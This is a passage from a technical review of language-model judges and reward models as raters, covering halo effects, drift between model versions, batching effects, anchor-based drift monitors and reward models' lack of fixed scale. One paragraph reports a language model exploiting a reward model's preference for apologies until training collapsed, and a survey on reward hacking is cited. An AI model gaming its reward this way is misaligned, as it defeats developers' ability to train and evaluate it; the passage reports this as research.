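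Separate calls have done less well in tests outside education. In PRIMEAPE, the multilingual comparison of answers on five criteria, Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls lowered the judges' average macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also wrote reasons, the drop was 3.0 points, and all 12 judges did worse. The reasons were twice as long in separate calls but supported the human verdict slightly less often.

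Rao and Callison-Burch ran three low-priced judges both ways on nine human-labelled datasets, including dialogues, health advice and chemistry answers. They were comparing the judges with cheaper classifiers, and they reached the same conclusions about accuracy and shared mistakes either way.

Separate calls could reduce halo without improving agreement with human labels if those labels contain halo too. In PRIMEAPE, one annotator labelled each pair of answers on all five criteria, so a judge with the same halo could match those labels better than a judge without it. There were also few chances for halo to cause mistakes, since annotators preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons.

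Developers who keep all the criteria in one call should at least vary the order of the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a criterion's position in the list affects its score when judges rate stories and summaries. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), reordering eight criteria for business ventures significantly changed GPT-5's scores on five of them. The paper recommends randomizing the order for each repeated run. This should even out the effects of position, but it may not stop a general impression from affecting the scores on every criterion.

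### Recognising strengths and weaknesses

Agreement with human marks on a single criterion can completely hide halo. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) tested three language models on 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. The human scores covered ten aspects of writing and came from 12 raters whom the researchers had selected for consistency.

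GPT-4.1 matched human scores for two aspects better when it gave a single overall score than when it scored those aspects directly. The rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.91 for the writers' willingness to communicate and from 0.85 to 0.93 for complexity.

This is possible because the human scores for the different aspects were nearly interchangeable. Overall quality correlated at 0.99 with complexity and 0.98 with willingness to communicate. The human raters gave their overall score first, which could have caused halo and inflated these correlations.

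Bannò and colleagues therefore also tested whether a rater can tell what a particular writer does well or badly. They put the scores for all ten aspects on a common scale and compared each with the writer's own average:

$$\Delta = \mu - z$$

Here *z* is the standardised score for one aspect and μ is the writer's average over all ten. An aspect counts as a weakness if Δ is at least one standard deviation above zero, and as a strength if it is at least one below. A grader that gives every aspect the same mark always has a Δ of zero, so it can't identify strengths or weaknesses.

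The table shows how well each rater found the strengths and weaknesses in the human reference scores. The measure is an F-score that penalises false alarms more than misses, and a rater that flagged every aspect would score about 12.

| Rater | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

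The results from Bannò and colleagues suggest that the language models were about as good as one human rater at finding strengths and weaknesses, and that neither was very good. Two human raters together did better than any of the models. Bannò and colleagues conclude that language models are better at finding weaknesses and humans at finding strengths, but the averages support this only weakly. Two of the three models were worse than the human at finding weaknesses, and Llama was better than the human at finding strengths. The models scored each aspect in a separate call, so the results may be worse when one call covers all ten.

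In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 315 pairs of answers to questions about images. In each pair, human annotators had preferred one answer by one criterion and the other answer by another. The researchers asked 25 models to compare the answers by one criterion at a time. On open-ended questions, the best model by this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split its preferences between conflicting criteria for 66.5% of the pairs. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three criteria would do so for 75% of pairs, and these questions had slightly more than three criteria on average, so the judges tended to favour one answer throughout even when each criterion was judged in a separate call.

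Because random guessing scores so well on that measure, Xiong and colleagues also counted how often a judge got both sides of a conflict right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best results were 44.9% for GPT-4o on open-ended questions and 65.8% for o4-mini on reasoning tasks.

### Which measures to trust on language model graders

The correlation between criteria can show whether a new prompt changes a grader's halo, although it can't show how much halo the grader has. If the same grader marks the same essays with the old and new prompts, the true halo stays the same, so any change in the correlation comes from the marking. The developer should have the grader mark each essay several times, to check whether the new prompt has merely added noise.

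Measures of agreement between criteria can make a grader look more discerning than it is. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) treats two criteria as if they were two raters and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the scores themselves. Across four criteria for summaries, alpha averaged 0.10 for one judge and 0.06 for another. These values were close to the experts' figure and far below that of crowdworkers, who seemed to treat the four criteria almost as one. But alpha also falls when a judge scores one criterion higher than another on every summary, so the low values are weaker evidence of discernment than they seem. The model that Eckes and Jin used has the same weakness.

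Residual correlations can help rank graders within one panel, as long as no family of models dominates it. They aren't reliable enough to show that language models have more or less halo than people.

The most trustworthy measures of halo use work whose quality is known to differ between criteria, such as the conflicting pairs in *Multi-Crit* or the writers' profiles in the study by Bannò and colleagues. Different people should label each criterion, or the human labels may contain the halo that the developer wants to detect. A developer without such labels can add spelling mistakes to an essay without obscuring its meaning. The grammar mark should then fall while the argument mark stays the same. If both fall, the grader has shown illusory halo, whatever the correlation between its marks on different criteria.

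## Drift over time and between model versions

A severity correction is useful only while the grader keeps marking as it did when its severity was measured. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied how long such corrections stay useful for people who rate a clinical skills examination in the United States. The corrections lost much of their value over a few months and in some cases eventually made the scores worse.

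### How examiners look for drift

One way to measure drift is to fit the many-facet Rasch model with a separate severity, α, for each rater in each day or session. A rater whose α rises from September to June has become harsher. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether Rasch methods could detect other changes in simulated raters. They could usually identify raters who began to avoid or favour the ends of the scale, provided the change was at least moderate. The effects of practice and fatigue were harder to detect, and the chance of finding them passed 50% only when they were very large. Myford's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* analysed the marking of a 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature. Some raters' accuracy changed as the marking progressed, and others began to use the marks on the scale differently.

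The other method slips old work back into the pile and compares the new marks with the old ones. This seems foolproof, but Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe a trap. In their example, an answer's second mark is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever its first mark was. The apparent drift then depends entirely on which answers the examiners pick:

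| Answers first marked 1 | Answers first marked 2 | First average | Second average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

This is regression to the mean again, because answers picked for their high marks include many that were lucky the first time. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid it by taking all the answers with the same first mark and comparing the marks a second rater gave in the original session with the marks from the later session. They point out that the problem also arises when an automated scoring system replaces an older one, so a developer shouldn't choose anchor essays by the old judge's scores.

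### What can change in a judge

Unlike a human rater, a language model with fixed weights does not get tired, gain experience or remember earlier essays between separate calls. Its scores can still shift if somebody replaces the model with a new version, or changes the prompt or the serving system (the software and hardware that run the model). They can also shift if the prompt contains other material, such as essays the judge has already marked.

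Changing a judge's prompt can shift its scores more than replacing the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Its scores for summaries fell by 10% to 23% of the scale, depending on the criterion. Replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash under the original prompt raised the scores by 3% to 7%.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, hardly affected average scores in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of 12 essay graders. Sunkavalli had 11 of them mark at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and no grader's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

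### Five new versions, the same essays

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models that had marked the same 977 Portuguese essays. The table shows how the average score changed and how well each version agreed with the human scores.

| Change of model | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
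| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they had no common direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one version and much stricter with the next.

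Sunkavalli predicted "silent" drift, in which severity changes while weighted kappa stays the same. The data refuted this, since kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive. Some of the change in kappa comes directly from the shifts in severity, which affect kappa but not correlation. Correlation barely moved, and even rose slightly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 began marking 133 points lower.

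If a school had marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's equally good essays with Sonnet 4.6, its students would have seemed to decline by about three quarters of a standard deviation. A correction made for one version can also be wrong for the next. Nova Lite averaged 148 points below the human scores, so a developer might add 148 points to every mark. Nova 2 Lite averaged only 23 points below, so the same correction would make its marks 125 points too high on average. The corrections that Harik and colleagues studied took months to become inaccurate, but a correction for a language model can become inaccurate on the day of an upgrade.

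### How many anchor essays a monitor needs

To detect such shifts, Sunkavalli compared both versions' marks on the same anchor essays with a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s / \sqrt{m}}$$

For each essay, *d* is the new mark minus the old one, where each mark is the average of three scorings. *d̄* is the average of these differences, *s* is their standard deviation, and *m* is the number of essays. Comparing each essay with itself mostly cancels out the effect of essay quality.

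With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, and a false alarm rate of 4% to 6%. Detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the pairs. Even at the low end, the standard error with 20 essays is 47/√20, or about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the same shift is about four standard errors.

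Monitoring kappa is less efficient. It had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. A change in kappa also doesn't show whether the judge became harsher or more lenient.

These tests came after the planned study. All five comparisons were between openly named versions on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and may reflect changes in the serving system as well as in the models. The results therefore show how easily a monitor can detect a shift of a given size, but not how often providers change a judge without notice. To watch for unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every grader mark 12 fixed essays at three points during the study. All 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed when it became unavailable, but an outage like this is much easier to notice than a change in marks.

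### When the average is not enough

A new version can also change which work it rates higher, or stop distinguishing between good and bad work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of models with downloadable weights, which rules out hidden changes by a provider. The models scored machine learning research proposals, including some with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed.

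In the table, shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and a positive shift means the new version is stricter. Separation is the distance between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, also in standard deviations.

| Change of model | Shift | Separation | Top 30% of proposals replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
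| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Gemma's average shift could be due to chance, but it combines two opposite changes. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third. Zhang and Yang class this as a change of order, which adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct. The new version may still be an improvement, since it separates sound proposals from flawed ones far better, but its scores are hard to compare with the old ones.

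Mistral's change was a failure because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it could apparently detect the differences, but its scores did not reflect them. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation. Scores for computer code did not collapse, so a developer who tested the new version only on code would have missed the failure.

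The 59% turnover in the best proposals overstates the effect of the new version. With so many ties, the choice of the top 30% is largely arbitrary, and the old version's rankings were already hard to reproduce. Compared with repeated scoring by the same version, the new version of Mistral added only 14 percentage points of turnover, while Qwen's added 12 and Gemma's added 35.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before switching judges. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or if it barely distinguishes sound work from flawed work, the developer should not use it. If the ranking changes more between the old and new judges than between two runs of the same version, their scores can't be combined, and the developer should rescore the old work or keep the old judge. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, calibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose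 the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then applied them unchanged to the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the result was a recommendation to calibrate.

That test also showed why the anchors must resemble the real work. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on a wider set of proposals. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of the wider set, and calibrating on the anchors reduced this only to 19%.

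A judge that compares pairs of answers is less exposed to changes in severity, since harshness towards both answers cancels out. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) replaced the judge while keeping the answers fixed, mostly using paired comparisons. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains were from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. On one set of deliberately misleading pairs, that change raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points between successive MiniMax releases.

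Two versions with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy stays the same although 100 verdicts have changed. Newer releases were also still biased by the order of the answers. When the two answers swapped places, the MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts, with the latest release at 14.7%.

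### Other work in the same prompt

Developers often save money by putting many items into one prompt, and the judge's progress through that batch is the closest equivalent of a long marking session. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compares the relevance scores that models give search results in a batch with those they give the same results one at a time. Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro typically gave far lower scores in the batch, except to results at the very front, while GPT-4o's scores were close to those it gave separately. When the results were split into smaller batches, scores could peak at the start of each. A human marker who grew harsher until each break would produce a similar pattern, but here it comes from the results' position in the prompt.

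Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how often a model's verdict on an item depends on the other items in its batch in *Judged in Company*. They assigned 2,000 items to random batches of 25, then shuffled them into new batches. Reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of five small models' decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed far fewer. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after reshuffling. One student's answer was marked correct when graded alone but only partly correct in two of three batches, each time with high confidence.

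AUROC hardly noticed. It differed by between −0.033 and +0.010 from its value when the small models marked each item separately. A simple model explains how so many decisions can change with so little effect on the overall ranking. Suppose the judge passes an item when an underlying score is above the median, and the batch accounts for a share *D* of the variation in that score. The probability that a new batch changes the decision is then

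$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi}$$

If the batch accounts for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions change, and if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% change. A small shift is enough to move an item near the cut-off across it. When the task was easy, such as deciding whether a review was positive, new batches changed fewer than 4% of decisions.

Marking the same batch in several orders and taking a majority vote only partly solves this. After nine orders, 52% to 60% of the changes remained, because each item was still marked alongside the same others. Even a majority vote over 15 entirely different batches disagreed with marking each item separately on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, so batching also shifts some verdicts consistently.

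A judge can also mark items one after another in a conversation that keeps all its earlier verdicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier exchanges before asking them a yes-or-no question about code, a forum comment or a meal. In 15.3% of the conditions, the most common answer differed from the one given without a history. Five exchanges had about as much effect as 50, so the effect does not look like fatigue, which should grow with the number of exchanges.

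The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit reports that earlier verdicts push models towards "no", even when half of those verdicts were "yes". But applying the paper's formula to its own averages makes "no" 5 to 11 percentage points less common after every kind of history. A follow-up with two small models also found that "yes" became more likely. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but weak evidence that a run of rejections leads to another rejection. Judging each item in a fresh context avoids the problem in either case. Xie and Alanwar recommend this at least for ambiguous items, and note that storing the shared instructions for reuse saves most of the extra cost.

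### A worse product or a changed judge

Many companies have a judge score their product's answers continuously and raise an alarm when the average falls. The average can fall because the product got worse or because the judge got stricter. Li distinguishes these causes with an anchor set of 200 items that people have already scored. After every few ordinary answers, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. A worse product can't change these scores, because the anchors never pass through the product. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

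For each anchor, Li converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

Here *y* is the judge's score and *h* the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores all the anchors, which gives a baseline average *q*. The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a balance of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies the balance by

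$$1 + \lambda(q - g)$$

The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results and is capped so that the balance never becomes negative. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and λ is 1. An anchor with a *g* of 0.4 multiplies the balance by 1.1, and one with a *g* of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses cancel out on average. If it has become harsher and every *g* is now 0.4, the balance passes 100 after 49 anchors.

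An unchanged judge's balance could also reach 100 by luck, but the chance is at most 1%. If many gamblers each start with 1 and make only fair bets, their average balance stays at 1. If each stops on reaching 100, at most 1 in 100 can ever get there, because otherwise the average would be above 1. This limit holds however often anyone checks the balances. With five criteria and separate bets on harshness and leniency, there are ten balances, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 by luck is at most 10%.

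Unlike the betting test, an ordinary test does not limit the overall chance of a false alarm when somebody repeats it after every new score. Each repetition is another chance of a false alarm, so the overall rate can rise above the 5% of a single test. In Li's simulations, an ordinary test repeated on a moving window of recent scores raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The betting test did so in 2 of 60 runs.

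A second set of bets tracks the product's scores. If only this set triggers an alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a fixed waiting period afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can trigger the product alarm first.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the first 300, and rescored an anchor after every fifth answer. The table shows how many of 60 runs ended with each verdict. The waiting period was 300 answers for the stricter prompt.

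| Change and verdict | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No change, verdict "judge" (false alarm) | 2 | 2 |
| New, more lenient model, verdict "judge" | 60 | 50 |
| Stricter prompt, verdict "judge" | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse product, verdict "judge" | 53 | 60 |
| Worse product only, verdict "product" | 41 | 56 |
| Worse product only, verdict "judge" (wrong) | 2 | 2 |

The new model never led to a wrong verdict against the product, but this was an easy test, because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new model gave higher ones. The stricter prompt was a more informative test. On assistant answers, the method correctly gave the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs, compared with 91 when the waiting period was only 50 answers. In half of these runs the product had also got worse. "Judge" still counts as the right verdict there, so a company would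 have to fix the judge before it could discover the problem with its product.

The method is much less reliable with few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs. When the simulated change in the judge was larger, the method with the same small budget wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Detection was slow even with the full budget, taking a median of 498 answers to detect the new model on assistant answers. Li's test compares each anchor with the average of the whole set, so differences between anchors add noise. Comparing each anchor with its own earlier score, as the audit did, would probably be faster.

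The test also measures only the average gap for each criterion. A change like Gemma's, which made the judge stricter with weak work and more lenient with strong work, could go undetected because the two shifts may cancel out. A collapse to a single score, like Mistral's, could also go undetected if that score were near the old average. A developer should therefore also track the spread of the anchor scores and their correlation with the human scores.

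### Which methods transfer

Of the checks used on human raters, rescoring old work transfers best to language models, and it works better on them than on people. A person may recognise an essay they marked last month, or mark more carefully when they suspect a check. A model used as a judge has no memory of its previous calls, so a developer can give it the same anchors (work that has already been scored) every week. However, a new version may have been trained on them. Zhang and Yang tested whether models could identify the proposals in their study by title, and found that Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% and Qwen 3.5 only 12%. This doesn't prove that the proposals were in the training data, but it is a good reason to keep anchors private.

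Estimating severity separately for each period also works for model judges, but a new period should begin when the model or prompt changes, not on a calendar schedule. Human severity often changes gradually, so statistical models can improve their estimates by assuming that this week's severity is close to last week's. If a judge changes overnight, that assumption would make the sudden change look gradual. When the date of a possible change is unknown, a test that allows continuous checking is more suitable.

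Methods for detecting rater fatigue have little use across separate calls. They could help within a batch if the item's position replaces time, but a developer can test for an effect more directly by having the judge mark the same item first, in the middle, last and alone. Unlike a human rater, the judge can do this with no memory of the other three markings.

A developer who has kept a model's weights can run the old version again, but can't restore a human rater's earlier way of marking. If a provider hosts the judge, the old version is available only until the provider withdraws it, so the developer should have both versions mark the anchors before the switch.

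Drift is easier to detect in a panel of people than in a shared model judge. If one teacher on a panel becomes harsher, comparing their marks with the others' will show it. Upgrading a shared judge changes every mark at once, so without anchors there may be nothing to compare the new marks with.

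## Reward models treated as raters

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. Training changes the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Rewards differ from an essay grader's marks in that most have no fixed scale and the answers change in response to them.

### A number or a written judgement

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after people have chosen the better answer in each pair. If the two rewards are *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

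$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when its reward equals its rival's, a 73% chance when its reward is 1 higher, and an 88% chance when it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices more probable. The formula is the same as the Rasch model for passing or failing work, with the rival answer's reward in place of the judge's severity.

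A generative reward model is a language model judge whose verdicts serve as rewards. It writes out a judgement before it gives a score or picks an answer, so it can refuse, answer the question itself or change sides. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for one-digit ratings in 55,536 requests. The model refused 70 times and reached the eight-token limit 233 times. A scalar reward model can do none of this because it writes no text, and it returns a number even for an answer it has no good basis for rating.

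That number can still measure the wrong thing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high rewards to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained exploited this pattern until training collapsed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn such a preference. If most of the preferred answers in the training data are polite or detailed, the reward model may favour politeness and detail even where they are irrelevant.

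Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer under its own prompt and under four unrelated ones. Five widely used reward models gave the highest reward under the correct prompt for 88% to 99% of answers, while random guessing would do so for 20%. These models were therefore not rating style alone, although the test would not detect a modest bonus for apologies.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that generative reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on validation tasks than those that gave only a verdict. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the reward models to train another model.

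### Why pairwise data can't reveal severity

Suppose a reward model becomes more lenient and adds *c* to the reward of every answer to a prompt. The difference between any two of those answers stays the same:

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

The predicted preference depends only on this difference, so it doesn't change either. The lenient and original reward models fit the pairwise data equally well, however many pairs there are. The constant can also differ for every prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same proof and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

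The same gap can exist between whole subjects. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare code only with code and prose only with prose, the data give no basis for comparing rewards across the two. The same problem arises when teachers mark different classes with no essay in common.

Here are four answers to two prompts, before and after a reward model adds 5 to every answer to the second prompt.

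| Prompt | Answer | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | C | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | D | −2 | 3 |

A still beats B by 1, and C still beats D by 1. A developer who picks the best answer to each prompt gets A and C either way. Training that compares answers to the same prompt is also unaffected. One common method samples a group of answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each, which removes the constant. Even without that step, the constant raises the prompt's average reward by the same amount whatever the language model writes, so it doesn't change which answers earn the most reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly points out that when a developer picks the best of many answers, sampling more can't make the choice systematically worse if the reward is wrong only by a constant.

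But a developer who keeps the two best answers overall would get A and B under the original rewards and C and D under the new ones. With a threshold of 0, the number of accepted answers would rise from two to four.

### Thresholds, averages and mixtures

Real thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public collections of answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities. For each of six reward models, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a HelpSteer sample. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Better answers might explain a little of the increase, since the average human rating for correctness is 2.96 in HelpSteer2 and 2.84 in HelpSteer.

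The reward models' scores also varied too much from prompt to prompt. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' rewards, but for almost none of the variation in human helpfulness ratings. Of 17 reward models, 10 penalised answers to longer prompts clearly more than the human ratings did.

Each prompt's constant can distort an average if the models under comparison answer different prompts. In each trial, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five language models to different mixes of prompts and ranked them by average reward. In 0 to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts. When every language model answers the same prompts, each prompt's constant affects them all equally and cancels out.

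The level of a prompt's rewards carries some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 extra answers to each HelpSteer prompt and subtracted the average reward of these extra answers from the rewards of the original answers. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, but it changed which answers ranked in the top 30% overall, and the new selection was worse. Before the subtraction, the selected answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Afterward the average was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower, with the largest drop for a model trained only on pairs. Pairwise training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, but the model probably computes rewards from features that occur across many prompts, which would explain why the constant is still informative.

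Absolute ratings can supply information that pairwise comparisons lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average human rating. With that information, the larger model's top 30% of answers had an average rating 0.12 points higher, but the model was slightly less accurate at choosing between answers to the same prompt (75.3% compared with 76.1%). A benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would therefore have given a higher score to the model that was worse at selecting data. It is less clear that the selection matters for later training, because language models trained on data chosen with and without the prompt averages subtracted performed about equally well in a preliminary test.

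If a developer adds the rewards from two models, any constants still cancel within a prompt, but the model with larger reward differences between answers has more influence on the sum. In *reward-lens* (2026), the gap between the better and the worse answer was typically 4 to 10 units for the reward model Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for another called ArmoRM, so a plain sum would nearly always rank answers as Skywork does. Group-based training often divides the sum by its own spread, but *AeSlides* (2026) shows that the component with the largest spread still dominates, so the developer has to rescale the rewards before adding them.

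Adding a constant to one model's rewards can again change which answer wins if a cautious developer uses the lower of the two rewards for each answer. Suppose one model gives A 2 and B 1, and the other gives A 5 and B 6. The lower rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. If the second model's rewards were both 5 points lower, it would still rank B above A, but the lower rewards would be 0 for A and 1 for B, so B would win.

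### Halo in reward models with several outputs

Some reward models give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style. Developers usually train these outputs on human ratings rather than preference pairs, so the correlations between those ratings are a natural baseline when looking for halo.

The table shows how closely the human ratings for four other attributes follow those for helpfulness, as reported in *HelpSteer2* (2024).

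| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness outputs would only match the correlation in the training labels. The same correlation between helpfulness and verbosity would be a strong sign of halo. The labels may themselves contain halo.

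A simple comparison with the labels can also exaggerate halo, because random errors in human ratings weaken the correlations between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the reliability of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings as 0.73, meaning that 73% of their variation isn't random error. Suppose the ratings for another attribute are equally reliable, the errors are independent, and the two qualities really correlate at 0.6. The human ratings would then correlate at only 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44. The outputs of a reward model that measured both qualities perfectly would correlate at 0.6, so the model would seem to have added 0.16 of halo.

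No published study appears to have applied a proper halo statistic to reward models trained on HelpSteer-type ratings. Such a study would correlate the errors of different outputs, much as *LLM Judges as Raters* correlated the residuals of essay graders.

The closest substitute is an experiment in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a reward model to rate answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. A language model edited 200 good answers to damage one quality at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. This is like adding spelling mistakes to an essay to see whether the mark for argument falls.

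| Damaged quality | Fall in its own output | Average fall in the other four | Largest fall among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 (compliance) |
| Compliance with instructions | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.39 (fidelity) |
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.86 (compliance) |
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 (compliance) |
| Fidelity to context and tone | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 (compliance) |

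Damaging one quality always lowered that quality's output the most, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the five outputs distinguish the qualities. But the other four outputs fell by 51% to 74% as much on average. Damaging clarity lowered the accuracy output by 0.63, about four times as much as damaging accuracy did.

Some of this spillover may be warranted. The edits to clarity may have been more drastic than the others, and a muddled answer can obscure facts or break an instruction about format. Human scores for all five qualities of the edited answers would show how much the other outputs should have fallen, but the study doesn't report any.

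Wang and colleagues also removed the part of each output that the other four could predict, and did the same for the labels. The remainder of each output correlated at 0.59 to 0.79 with the remainder of its own label, so the five outputs carry more than a general impression. These correlations don't show how much halo the reward model adds. And because the labels came from two language models, any halo in them would count as correct.

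The separate outputs make little difference to how well the model ranks answers. A version that predicted only the average of the five labels scored 65.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 66.0% for the version with five outputs. With a larger base model, the gap was about one point. Halo would do more harm if a developer used the outputs to identify what was wrong with an answer.

Some designs deliberately link the outputs to overall preference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one output on pairs and several others on attribute ratings, all from the same internal representation. They prove that under certain assumptions, the average attribute score is at least a constant times the overall reward, minus an allowance for error. They present this as an advantage, since a high overall reward then implies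 decent attribute scores. The same link could also make halo more likely. But the theorem is weak evidence for either effect, because it doesn't limit the size of the allowance, and a large enough allowance would make it hold for almost any reward model.

The most explicit halo finding comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), which reports that people rank generated images with attractive faces higher and that reward models trained on such preferences acquire the same bias. People showed less bias when asked which image was more faithful than when asked which they found more pleasing. Because these reward models give one overall score, the study shows that they can learn a halo effect from people, but not that they confuse separate criteria.

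### When the answers change and the reward model doesn't

In rater drift, the rater changes over time, but during training the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Scoring old anchor answers again can't reveal this problem, because a fixed scalar reward model gives them the same rewards every time.

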